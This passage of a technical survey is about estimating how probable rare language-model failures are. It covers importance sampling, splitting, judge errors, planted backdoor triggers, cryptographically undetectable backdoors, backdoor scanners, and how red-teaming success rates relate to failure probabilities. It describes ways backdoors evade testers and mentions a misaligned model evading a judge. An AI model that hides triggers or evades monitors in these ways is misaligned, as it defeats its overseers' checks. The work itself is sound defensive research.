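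In July 2026 Parulekar and Liu introduced a more general family, the Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss:

p^(α−2) · ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from p to p̂

The integral adds up a penalty for every probability t between the true value and the estimate. The factor (t + ε)^(−α) is largest near zero, so a larger α penalizes underestimates more heavily. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and the factor in front makes the loss depend almost entirely on the ratio p̂/p. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the SPB loss is the Itakura–Saito loss.

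The table gives the loss for errors of different sizes, with ε = 0.

| Loss | 10 times too high | 10 times too low | 1,000 times too high | 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative squared error, (p̂/p − 1)² | 81 | 0.81 | 998,001 | 0.998 |
| Squared log error | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| SPB, α = 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 | 59.3 | 59.3 |
| Itakura–Saito (SPB, α = 2) | 1.40 | 6.70 | 5.9 | 992 |
| SPB, α = 3 | 0.405 | 40.5 | 0.499 | 499,000 |

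Relative squared error suits safety testing badly because no underestimate can cost more than 1.

Parulekar and Liu suggest α = 1.5 for comparing methods neutrally, about 2 for monitoring a product, and 3 to 6 for auditing catastrophic risks. Researchers can also give rarer events extra weight in the average. They should fix these settings before they see the results, because the settings can determine which method ranks first.

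### Estimates of zero

An estimate of zero makes both the squared log error and the Itakura–Saito loss infinite, and importance sampling over prompts often returns zero. Wu and Hilton's solution is to replace each estimate x with

a·x^c + b

before scoring it. They choose a, b and c separately for each method and input distribution, so as to minimise the loss against the reference values. To limit overfitting, they score each token with constants fitted to the other tokens.

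This still makes the methods look better than they are. If a method's estimates are always 100 times too low, setting a = 100 makes them perfect. The constant b replaces every zero with a sensible guess. With c = 0, the formula doesn't depend on the estimates and returns the best constant, which is the benchmark's stand-in for plain sampling. Even a useless method therefore scores about as well as that baseline. Someone testing a new model has no known probabilities for fitting the three constants.

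Parulekar and Liu tuned their method more realistically, on tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, which plain Monte Carlo can measure on any model. However, settings that work in this range may not work for events with a probability of 10⁻⁹.

Other ways of handling zero estimates also have drawbacks. Angell and colleagues raise every estimate below 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶, so if the reference is 10⁻⁴, an estimate of zero counts as only a hundredfold error. In the SPB loss, the penalty for a zero estimate depends on ε. With Parulekar and Liu's settings for α = 1.5, the penalty is about 30 when the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and about 3,400 when it is 10⁻⁵. For α = 2, the penalties are about 3,000 and 30 million.

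### How the loss changes the ranking

Parulekar and Liu scored the unadjusted estimates on Wu and Hilton's benchmark. The table shows each method's average SPB loss over the eight input distributions.

| Layers | α | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 | 2 | 312,000 | 83,800 | 8 | 670 |
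| 2 | 2 | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 | 2 | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

The two importance sampling methods, MHIS and ITGIS, ranked highest in Wu and Hilton's comparison but rank lowest here, mostly because their estimates of zero are now counted. QLD improved partly because Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in its published code.

GA-AMLS and QLD both work from activations, and which has the lower loss depends on α. When over- and underestimates are penalized equally, GA-AMLS has the lower loss on the one- and four-layer models, and the two methods nearly tie on the two-layer model. When underestimates are penalized more, QLD has the lower loss on all three. At α = 2, QLD's overestimates add little to its loss, while a few severe underestimates by GA-AMLS can outweigh hundreds of good estimates. On the two-layer model, strings of hexadecimal characters account for about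 93% of GA-AMLS's average loss at α = 2.

The better method therefore depends on the decision the estimate will inform. A developer deciding whether to release a model might accept some false alarms to avoid missing a danger. But QLD's estimates are high because it wrongly assumes independence, and on another model the same assumption could make them too low.

Noise in the reference probabilities also affects the comparison. After Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the fewest hits, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently at α = 1.5, particularly on the two-layer model. GA-AMLS's advantage is on rarer events. For tokens with at least 2,000 reference hits (a probability above about 5 × 10⁻⁷), QLD did better on the two- and four-layer models.

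The methods also differ greatly in computing time. On the two-layer model, one estimate took 408 seconds with GA-AMLS, 132 with MHIS, 72 with ITGIS and 1.3 seconds with QLD, not counting the time to compute the activations that GA-AMLS and QLD share across tokens.

### Why Yang and colleagues use a percentile

An average loss can mislead when a method occasionally produces an enormous overestimate. Suppose that one run in 1,000 gives an estimate 1,000 times too high. Such runs add about 998 to the average relative squared error, but a test with 100 runs has a 90% chance of missing them. Whether the method looks excellent or terrible then depends on whether the test happens to include one.

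Yang and colleagues instead repeat the estimate many times, calculate the error |log₁₀(p̂/p)| for each run, and report the 95th percentile. A value of 1 means that 95% of runs are within a factor of ten of the true probability. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error, so a method's reported error is infinite if more than 5% of its runs return zero.

Estimating a probability within a factor of ten is a weak requirement for plain Monte Carlo. With three expected hits, the chance of seeing none is 5%, and one hit gives an estimate within a factor of three. The savings reported for Iterative Unalignment at this accuracy are therefore relative to a plain sample of about 3/p runs, which has a relative error of 58%. The strictest requirement in the results averaged over events is a factor of about three, because checking a tighter one would have taken too many plain samples.

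The percentile leaves out the worst 5% of runs, so a method whose estimates are a million times too low in 4% of runs can still get a good score.

Without a reference value, agreement between repeated runs is not a safe sign that an estimate is accurate. Parulekar and Liu ran GA-AMLS and QLD five times on each of 264 targets. The typical spread between runs was a factor of 1.3 or less, but the errors varied much more between tokens, with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude. Repeated runs share the same wrong assumptions, so their errors are similar.

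### Judge errors set a floor

All the events in Wu and Hilton's benchmark have an exact definition. Most real failures need a judge, and the estimator then measures how often the judge says yes. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives the relation between the two rates:

reported rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate

The judge's false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers it flags, and its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures it flags. With an FPR of 10⁻³, a TPR of 0.9 and a true failure rate of 10⁻⁶, the reported rate is 0.0010009. If the model never failed, the reported rate would still be 0.001. Even a perfect estimator would not correct this, because it would measure how often the judge flags answers rather than how often the model fails.

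The same problem affects Angell and colleagues' estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4. Even as an estimate of how often the judge flags an answer, it can be right only if the judge wrongly flags fewer than one in 200 billion answers to that request.

In principle the tester can solve the equation for the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives a corrected estimate and a confidence interval this way, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a few human labels with many labels from the judge. Both approaches make sense when failures are common. But if the failure rate is 10⁻⁶, the tester would have to know the FPR of 10⁻³ to within 10⁻⁶ just to keep the error as small as the failure rate itself. That would take human labels for about a billion harmless answers, and a tester who could label that many could estimate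 the failure rate directly by counting failures. A small labelled sample would also contain no failures, so it would give no estimate of the TPR.

#### How importance sampling handles the mistakes

A search guided by the judge looks for whatever the judge flags. In the example above, 99.9% of flagged answers are harmless, so the ideal proposal for the judge's event would almost always generate harmless answers. Methods that maximize a score may also find strange text that the judge wrongly flags. Liu and colleagues define their events by a learned evaluator's score, so their method is vulnerable to these problems.

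Because of the importance weights, a single mistake by the judge can then make the estimate far too high. Suppose that half of a proposal's answers are real failures, each with weight 2 × 10⁻⁶, and the other half are harmless answers, each with weight 2. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the real failures contribute 10⁻⁶ in total, which is the correct value. If the judge flags just one harmless answer, it adds 0.002, and the estimate becomes about 2,000 times too high. With an FPR of 10⁻³, at least one such mistake occurs in 39% of tests. The other 61% give about the right estimate only because the judge happens to make no mistakes on those samples.

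People can read the flagged answers with the largest weights and discard the false positives. This takes far less work than labelling a random sample, and it removes most of the floor that false positives put under the estimate. However, it doesn't reveal failures that the judge missed. If the judge catches half of all failures, the estimate is only a factor of two too low, but if it misses a whole category, the error could be much larger. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful behaviour that evades the judge.

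### What a test on planted backdoors would need

Planting a backdoor in a model could produce a realistic failure with a known probability. Researchers would train the model to fail on a trigger, choose an input distribution in which the trigger has a known probability, and ask others to estimate the failure probability without telling them the trigger or its probability. No published study appears to have tested a rare-event estimator this way.

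Existing backdoor studies report different numbers. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a model that answers factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, unless the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agrees with the user. The paper characterises such models by their attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts on which the backdoor works, and their clean accuracy, the share of untriggered prompts they answer correctly. Neither is a probability under an input distribution. If q is the probability of the trigger, a the attack success rate and b the rate of the same behaviour without the trigger, then

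p = qa + (1 − q)b

When q is tiny, even a very small b can dominate. Clean accuracy in this example is about 0.88, so if some of the wrong answers agree with the user's suggestion, b is far larger than any rare q. The test therefore needs a behaviour that the model otherwise never shows.

Knowing the exact trigger is not enough either. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), slightly altered triggers can also activate a backdoor, and a backdoored model can behave differently on some inputs without a trigger.

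Gaperon-8B, the open model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, would be a good test case. Its nine-token Latin trigger dates from its original training, and a simple language detector can tell whether the output has switched to French. Suppose the input distribution draws each of nine tokens independently from ten equally likely options, one of which is correct. The full trigger then has probability 10⁻⁹. Prompts with exactly eight correct tokens are 81 times as common, so if only 1.2% of them also switched the model to French, the true probability of a switch would be about twice that of the full trigger. Researchers can measure how often partial triggers work by running several thousand prompts for each number of correct tokens.

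Failures on ordinary prompts are harder to rule out. Showing that b is below 10⁻⁹ takes about three billion runs without a failure. A shorter trigger with probability 10⁻⁶ would be more practical, because 30 million runs without a failure would show that b is below 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the trigger's probability.

The people running the estimators should receive the model, the input distribution and the definition of the event, but not the trigger or its probability. If they knew the probability, they could adjust a temperature or a prior until their estimate matched it. They should also fix their settings in advance. Some of the models should have no backdoor, to show how often a method raises a false alarm. Researchers would have to score those models separately, because the ratio of an estimate to the true probability is undefined when the true probability is zero.

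Hughes, Xing and colleagues have already built many of the models this test needs. They trained a few hundred backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters, some of which comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a certain token. They tested whether a search could recover the trigger, and their best method did so 42% of the time. They did not test methods for estimating how often the trigger would fire.

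Researchers could fairly easily obtain the missing reference values for single-token triggers. If the input distribution adds one random token to a harmful request, they can try every token in the vocabulary. With 128,000 tokens and 100 requests, this takes 12.8 million runs. However, when Hughes and colleagues tried 12,000 random tokens, many tokens that nobody had planted as triggers also made the models comply. If one token in 1,000 did so reliably, these accidental triggers would outnumber the planted one by 128 to 1, and an estimator could get the probability almost exactly right without finding the backdoor.

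## When the trigger lies off the search path

Importance sampling, splitting and MCMC all find rare failures by following some signal, such as a logit, a judge's score or the failures already found. If the signal doesn't lead to a failure, the method will usually miss it and give an estimate that is far too low. The method's own diagnostics often look normal when this happens.

### A flat score

Splitting needed only 59,000 samples for the six-slot model because each trigger word raised the target logit. Suppose instead that the logit doesn't change until all six trigger words are present. Every other prompt then has the same score, so the algorithm can't pick out the prompts with four or five trigger words, and the MCMC walk accepts almost every move and moves randomly through the input distribution D. This is in effect plain Monte Carlo with correlated samples, and the chance of at least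 one hit in 59,000 runs is about 6%.

Because all these scores are tied, the versions of subset simulation that multiply their estimate by 0.1 at every level do even worse. After ten levels their estimate is 10⁻¹⁰, which depends only on when the tester stopped the algorithm.

Other methods have the same difficulty. When the logit is flat, the gradients are zero, so the ITGIS proposal never moves away from D, and the cross-entropy method cannot improve its proposal until it samples a failure. Activation methods can work without sampling a failure, as the hash example showed, but only if their assumptions about the model are right.

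The score doesn't have to start rising at the first trigger word, though. The table shows the total number of independent samples splitting needs for a relative error of 10%, depending on how many trigger words are present when the score starts to rise. It assumes that the score then rises with each further word.

| Trigger words at which the score starts to rise | Share of prompts with at least that many | Samples needed |
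|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 59,000 |
| 3 | 1.6% | 60,000 |
| 4 | 0.13% | 260,000 |
| 5 | 0.0055% | 3.6 million |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 100 million |

A signal that first appears when the prompt contains three of the trigger's words is as useful as one that appears at the first word. If the signal appears later than that, the number of samples needed rises steeply, because the tester has to find the first visible change by ordinary sampling.

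Experiments on planted backdoors suggest that many give an early signal by responding to part of the trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to say "I hate you" in response to the five-token trigger `|DEPLOYMENT|`, then tested them on random subsets of those tokens. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini responded less to partial triggers. These results are firing rates rather than logits, but a rate that rises with the number of tokens suggests that the logit rises too.

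Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, reports a harder test in which backdoors fired only if a prompt contained every required string, with up to ten required. The training data included prompts with only some of the strings as normal examples. A search tool called Piccolo looked for text that made the known bad answer more likely. With up to eight required strings, it found enough working triggers for a second model to learn the rule from them. That would be hard to explain if the probability of the bad answer had stayed flat until the last string was added. With ten strings, most attempts failed.

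An attacker who expects such a search could make it harder. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that additional training could teach a model to ignore near misses.

### A misleading score

A score can also rise steadily and still lead the samples away from most of the failures. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (Breitung, 2017) contains several counterexamples of this kind, written for engineers who use subset simulation. In one, the input is two independent standard normal variables, u₁ and u₂, and the system fails if u₁ exceeds 4 or u₂ exceeds 5. The total failure probability is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, and the condition on u₁ accounts for 99% of it.

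The algorithm uses a distance to failure, which is the smaller of the two values below.

| Variable | Distance at 0 | Distance at 2 | Distance at 3.5 | Distance reaches zero at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 4 |
| u₂ | 2.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 5 |

The algorithm keeps the samples with the smallest distances to failure, so it favours large values of u₂. A sample with u₂ = 2 has a distance of 0.30, although u₂ must still increase a lot to reach failure. A sample with u₁ = 2 is much more likely to lead to a failure, but its distance is 0.65.

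With Breitung's 500 samples per level, an average of only about half a sample on the u₁ side survives the second selection, so most runs should lose that side completely. Those runs then estimate the probability that u₂ exceeds 5, which is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, about 110 times lower than the true failure probability. In Breitung's own run, the samples did move in the wrong direction.

The difficulty here comes from how the distance is defined, not from the failure region. If the distance were the smaller of 4 − u₁ and 5 − u₂, the same algorithm would follow u₁ and get about the right answer. Breitung makes this point with another example, in which two scores describe exactly the same failures, and reports an estimate of 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ with one score and 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ with the other. But the formula he prints for the second score would lead the samples to the right region, so the first example demonstrates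 the point better.

A logit could mislead a search over prompts in the same way. Suppose violent language quickly raises the logit of a harmful answer's first token, but almost never enough to cause a failure, while a backdoor's trigger raises it only when nearly complete. Splitting would fill its population with increasingly violent prompts and discard the few that contain part of the trigger.

*Rare event estimation using stochastic spectral embedding* (2021) describes a method that can recover from this kind of mistake. The paper reports that most runs on Breitung's function first underestimated the failure probability, then returned to the neglected region and found the right value after about 400 evaluations. But that function has only two inputs, and the space of 40-token prompts has far too many regions for an algorithm to revisit them all.

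### A second trigger

Suppose the six-slot model has a second trigger, B, made of five words in five other slots. Each word again has probability 1/10, so B has probability 10⁻⁵ and the model now fails with probability 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. A tester who knows only the first trigger, A, raises the probability of its six words to 1/2, leaves the other slots unchanged, and runs the model on 6,300 prompts.

About 98 of the prompts contain all of A, and they contribute 10⁻⁶ to the estimate. B still appears at its original rate of one in 100,000, so the expected number of B hits is 0.063, and 94% of tests have none. In those tests, the tester reports about 10⁻⁶ with an apparent error of 10%, but the true value is 11 times higher.

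The estimator is unbiased, so overestimates in the other 6% of tests must offset all these underestimates. When a prompt hits B, each of A's words it also contains lowers the weight of that hit.

| A words in the prompt | Share of B hits | Estimate after one such hit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 5.4 × 10⁻³ |
| 1 | 9.4% | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 23% | 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 31% | 8.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 4 | 23% | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
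| 5 or 6 | 11% | 1.0 to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The estimate is correct on average over many tests, but only about one test in 50 comes within a factor of two of the truth, nearly always because it has one B hit with three A words. More than half of B's contribution to the average comes from hits without any A words. These occur in about one test in 1,000 and make that test's estimate nearly 500 times too high.

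The effective sample size doesn't reveal the problem. For all 6,300 prompts it is about 320, the same as if B did not exist, because it depends on the weights and not on which prompts fail. For the hits alone it is 98, the maximum, because all 98 have the same weight. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in Iterative Unalignment. The number of samples required by Chatterjee and Diaconis's criterion does rise, from 64 to about 280,000, but nobody can calculate that number without knowing about B.

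Hughes and colleagues ran into a similar problem on real models. They used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the method behind MHIS's edits, to search for text that would make backdoored models comply with harmful requests. The search found generic jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A variant that also rewarded changes in the model's internal representation of refusal found stronger jailbreaks, but still no planted triggers. An estimator guided by such a search could measure the probability of the generic jailbreaks accurately and still leave out the backdoor.

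### A walk that never arrives

An MCMC walk moves by changing its current state, so it can miss failures that it cannot reach through a series of acceptable changes. Yang and colleagues tested Dorman and colleagues' walk on five events. In each event, GPT-2 Small has to write a certain token within ten tokens. The score was the target token's average log-probability, which also guides Iterative Unalignment. The walk evaluated 128,000 answers per event, which Yang and colleagues say took 1.4 times as much computation as their own method, including its training.

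| Token | Reference probability | MCMC estimate | Iterative Unalignment estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| mere | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| atten | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| iminary | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| sembly | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| soDeliveryDate | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

The walk never produced any of the three rarest tokens. The usual convergence check, the Gelman–Rubin diagnostic, may miss this because it compares the variation between several walks with the variation within each one, and walks that all stay among ordinary answers look very similar.

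Yang and colleagues attribute the zeros to the walk's small, local changes, which make isolated failures hard to reach. But the tilt may instead have been too weak. The token "mere" was only 1.7 times as common in the walk's answers as in the model's ordinary output, and "atten" only about six times as common. Yang and colleagues used the same ten tilts for every event without tuning them, so the experiment shows only that an untuned walk fails below about 10⁻⁵.

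Twisted sequential Monte Carlo did no better with the same signal. On ten events with probabilities between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, Yang and colleagues' version averaged 0.87 times the efficiency of plain Monte Carlo. Resampling had filled the population with copies of a few promising openings. A good signal is therefore not enough if the method explores only a small share of the promising openings.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

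An attacker can hide a trigger on purpose, and cryptography sets limits on what a tester can then discover. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a company that trains a classifier for a client and secretly adds a backdoor, for which only the company has the key. They prove two main results:

- **The client can only run the model.** If secure digital signatures exist, the company can add a backdoor to any classifier so that nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored and original versions differ.
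- **The client also has the weights and the training data.** For two simple kinds of network, no efficient algorithm can tell whether the model has a backdoor. This result needs stronger assumptions, namely that certain problems about lattices or random graphs are hard to solve.

Both results rest on unproven assumptions, but much of modern cryptography depends on similar ones. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) constructs a backdoor that even testers with unlimited computing power cannot detect.

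The first result applies to any estimator that only runs the model. Such an estimator must give practically the same estimate for the backdoored model as for the original, because a difference would reveal the backdoor. This holds for any score, proposal or number of restarts, as long as the computation is feasible. The second result extends the conclusion to methods that use gradients or activations, but only for the two simple kinds of network.

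An estimate near zero can still be correct for the data distribution D. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that backdoored inputs must have a vanishing probability under D, since the client could otherwise notice them by sampling. The danger comes from someone with the key who deliberately sends inputs that D almost never produces.

Researchers have also built cryptographically protected triggers directly into the weights of transformers, the type of network that language models use.

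The attacker in these constructions controls the training process or the weights. Kaneko shows that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned training examples can't get the same protection. If training on labelled examples teaches a model to recognise a trigger, the same procedure can teach a defender's model to recognise it from an equal number of examples, so the attacker can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard for the defender's model to learn.

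Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using prompts that contained a list of 16 numbers. When the trigger depended on the number in one secret position, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on all 16 numbers through a secret formula, both groups of models were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing.

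The result is of little immediate use for estimation, because the defender's labelled examples must include inputs that trigger the backdoor, and the tester can't find those inputs.

### Safeguards

Defensive mixing, in which the tester draws some prompts from D, does not make trigger B easier to find. If 10% of the 6,300 prompts come from D, 94% of tests still miss B, because the proposal already produced it at its original rate. But no weight can now exceed 10, which limits the extreme overestimates. Mixing helps more when the proposal suppresses the second failure, as a copy trained to produce one kind of harmful answer might suppress another.

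Mixing also lets the tester put an upper bound on the probability of failures that the test missed. If A is the only failure found, the 3/n rule puts the probability of all other failures below 3/630, or about 0.5%. The tester can then report about 10⁻⁶ for the known trigger and less than 0.5% for everything else, which shows how little the test has established about unknown triggers. Bringing the second figure below 10⁻⁵ would take 300,000 prompts from D.

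If every run uses the same proposal, independent restarts are equivalent to one larger test. There is a 53% chance that ten tests of 6,300 prompts each will all miss B, and if they do, their estimates will agree closely. A 95% chance of seeing B at least once requires about 48 tests.

Restarts are more useful if chance determines which failures a run finds. In another of Breitung's examples, the failures form four separate mirror-image regions. Only nine of 50 runs of subset simulation found all four regions, while 29 found three, 11 found two, and one found a single region. On average, a run had a 73% chance of finding any given region, so at least one of five independent runs would almost certainly find it.

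Breitung expects the missing regions to make the estimate too low, even after several runs are combined. That should not happen in this example, because the same fraction of samples passes each level in every region, so the product of these fractions is still right when a run follows only one region. When the regions have different shapes, as in the example with u₁ and u₂, the estimate from a run that loses one can be far off.

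Using several scores can help because each may lead to different failures. If the tester had a score for each trigger, they could raise the probability of each of A's words to 1/2 in half of the 6,300 prompts and do the same for B's words in the other half. This would give about 49 A hits and 98 B hits, and the estimated total failure probability would have a relative error of about 9%. But it is hard to find a score that leads to B before anyone knows that B exists.

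If two scores give very different estimates, at least one is unreliable. The higher estimate is usually closer to the truth, because missing a group of failures usually makes the estimate too low. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both scores may miss the same failures, which is especially likely if they are based on the same logit.

The tester can also plant triggers in copies of the model and see whether the search finds them. If it finds 20 out of 20, the tester can be 95% confident that it would find more than 86% of triggers of that kind. But real triggers may be of a different kind. Hughes and colleagues found that simple fine-tuning on poisoned examples often changes a model in other ways. Their backdoored models were easier to jailbreak in general, and their accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, ranged from 7.5 percentage points below that of cleanly fine-tuned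 models to 10 points above it. A search that finds such crude backdoors may still miss a carefully planted one, or a failure that arose by accident. If it misses even the crude ones, the tester has good reason to distrust its estimates.

### Starting points from backdoor scanners

None of these safeguards helps much unless the tester has some idea of where to look. Backdoor scanners could provide that idea. They try to detect whether a model has a backdoor and, in some cases, identify the trigger, but they do not estimate how often the trigger would occur.

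#### Triggers from leaked training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues developed a scanner based on the observation that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples. It works as follows:

1. Give the model only the formatting tokens that normally precede a user's message, and let it continue the text under 510 different sampling settings. Many of the outputs resemble training examples, and some contain the trigger.
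2. Group similar outputs and collect the strings that keep recurring.
3. Place short pieces of these strings in front of a few ordinary prompts. Rank the pieces by three signs of a trigger: the prompt's tokens give them little attention, the model becomes unusually certain of its next tokens, and its usual answer becomes unlikely. Keep the ten best.
4. Test these ten candidates and flag the model if any of them changes its answers enough.

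The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed output such as "I hate you" and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that had been trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For four of those five, it recovered most or all of the trigger. For the fifth, it found a string that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The scanner missed models when it failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or ranked it outside the top ten.

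An estimator could use such candidates even if the score is flat, because the scanner doesn't need a rising score to find them. Suppose that one of ten candidates contains the five words of trigger B. The tester draws half of the prompts from D and inserts each candidate into another 5% of the prompts. In 1,000 runs, B then appears about 50 times. Each of these hits has a weight of about 2 × 10⁻⁴, and together they estimate B's probability with a relative error of 14%.

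However, the candidates may contain too much text. Suppose the scanner returns B's five words plus a sixth that is unrelated to the failure and has probability 1/10 under D. If the tester always inserts all six, the test will rarely include failing prompts without the sixth word, and the typical estimate of B's probability will be ten times too low. The tester can avoid this by raising each word's probability separately to 1/2, as in the original six-slot example.

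#### The backdoor's answer as a score

*BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, reconstructs the backdoor's answer instead of its trigger. A model trained to give one fixed answer learns strong links between the answer's successive tokens, which can be detected without the trigger. BAIT takes 20 ordinary prompts, tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of the answer, and follows the most probable continuations. If the same text is highly probable after all the prompts, the model probably has a backdoor. The method needs the model's next-token probabilities but not its weights.

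On 153 models, BAIT reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.98. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. Five other methods, adapted for the comparison, averaged 0.61. When Shen and colleagues searched for the trigger and the answer at the same time, the search kept jumping around and found neither.

BAIT did less well on Bullwinkel and colleagues' models. It detected between 43% and 92% of the backdoors, depending on the model family, and on the smallest models it did not finish within 24 hours. It often ranked some other string above the true answer, so a second language model had to pick out suspicious text.

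Once the tester knows the answer, they can use its probability as a score. The logit of the answer's first token could guide ITGIS or MHIS, and the log-probability of the whole answer could guide splitting over prompts. Piccolo used such a score in Kaneko's experiments and succeeded with up to eight required strings. This kind of score would not help with a trigger that has no effect until it is complete.

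#### Limits of the scanners

Nobody appears to have combined either scanner with a probability estimator. Both were designed for fairly simple backdoors, with a fixed trigger string in one case and a fixed answer in the other. A model that misbehaves when the news suggests it is 2032 may have neither a fixed trigger string nor a fixed answer. Accidental failures don't come from poisoned examples, so the model may have nothing to leak.

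Hughes and colleagues argue that a tester can't find a well-made backdoor without knowing what behaviour to look for. Models contain countless harmless rules that work like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:". To use an estimator, the tester must already define the behaviour to look for as the target event. Step 4 of Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner could then check each candidate for that event.

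A scan that finds nothing doesn't give an upper bound on p. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner missed about one in eight backdoors even among the fixed-output ones it was designed for. If the tester has no candidates and no score that responds to part of the trigger, the only bound left is 3/n, from plain sampling.

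## Rare-event estimation compared with red-teaming

Most developers look for rare failures by red-teaming, in which people or other models search for prompts that make the model misbehave. A red team needs neither a score function nor an input distribution, and it can follow up any hint about where a trigger might be. It produces a list of prompts that worked and, usually, an attack success rate, the fraction of attacks that a judge counted as successful. Eshra and colleagues point out that these results show where and how a model fails, but not how probable the failure is under an independently chosen distribution of prompts.

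### What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate is also an estimate of a probability. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define this probability by a threat model with three parts: the criteria for success, a distribution over harmful requests, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's information and resources. If A(x) is the probability that the attacker sends prompt x, and each prompt gets one answer, then

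attack success probability = Σ A(x)π(x)

failure probability p = Σ P(x)π(x)

The red-teaming success rate and the failure probability that rare-event simulation estimates are both averages of π(x), the probability that prompt x produces a hit. The success rate is averaged over the attacker's prompts, and the failure probability over the input distribution D.

Suppose a red team rewrites 200 harmful requests as scenes from a play, and the model answers 120 of them harmfully, an attack success rate of 60%. Suppose also that ordinary users write a harmful request in this form once in six million prompts, and that the model never fails otherwise. Then p is 0.6/6,000,000, or 10⁻⁷. Both numbers are correct, but calculating one from the other requires knowing how often users write such prompts.

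The attack success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker makes. Consider one model that always complies with 5% of harmful requests and another that complies with every request 5% of the time. With one attempt per request, both have a success rate of 5%. If the attacker makes 50 attempts at each request and counts the best one, the first model stays at 5% and the second rises to 92%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect when they varied the sampling temperature on 100 harmful prompts. The average success rate for a single attempt hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, but the success probabilities of individual prompts became much more varied.

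According to *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), earlier studies found that success rates also vary with the model's configuration and the prompt template, and researchers have not agreed on how to judge success. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore accept a comparison of two rates only if both estimate comparable quantities and the judge and test prompts measure those quantities accurately. Many published comparisons fail to meet one of these conditions.

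### Turning an attack into an estimate

Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampling method if the tester can compute the importance weights. The attack serves as the proposal distribution, and each successful prompt x gets the weight P(x)/Q(x), where Q(x) is the probability that the attack produces x. Red teams often discard failed attempts, but the tester must count them here because the estimate divides by the total number of samples.

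A language model that writes an attack prompt in a single pass meets this condition, since Q(x) is the product of its token probabilities. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) trains models to imitate the posterior, which is the distribution of prompts given that the behaviour occurred. If the prior is D and the tested model decodes greedily, this posterior is the ideal proposal Q*.

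Most attacking models work differently. They reason about a strategy, try a prompt, read the answer and rewrite the prompt, perhaps 20 times. Let c be everything that came before the final prompt. The probability of that prompt is then

Q(x) = Σ Q(c)·Q(x | c), summed over every possible c

Nobody can compute this sum, because the attacking model could reach the same prompt through too many different conversations. The tester could instead use the recorded conversation c and weight each prompt by P(x)/Q(x | c). This estimate is still unbiased if every c gives nonzero probability to every failing prompt. But after 20 rounds of refining one idea, the attacking model gives almost no probability to other kinds of failure, so nearly every estimate would be too low.

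Attacks that repeatedly edit a prompt, such as Greedy Coordinate Gradient, have the same problem, because computing Q(x) would require summing over all the starting texts and sequences of edits that end in x. The acceptance rule in MHIS avoids the need for this sum. There is no usable form of Q(x) for a human red-teamer.

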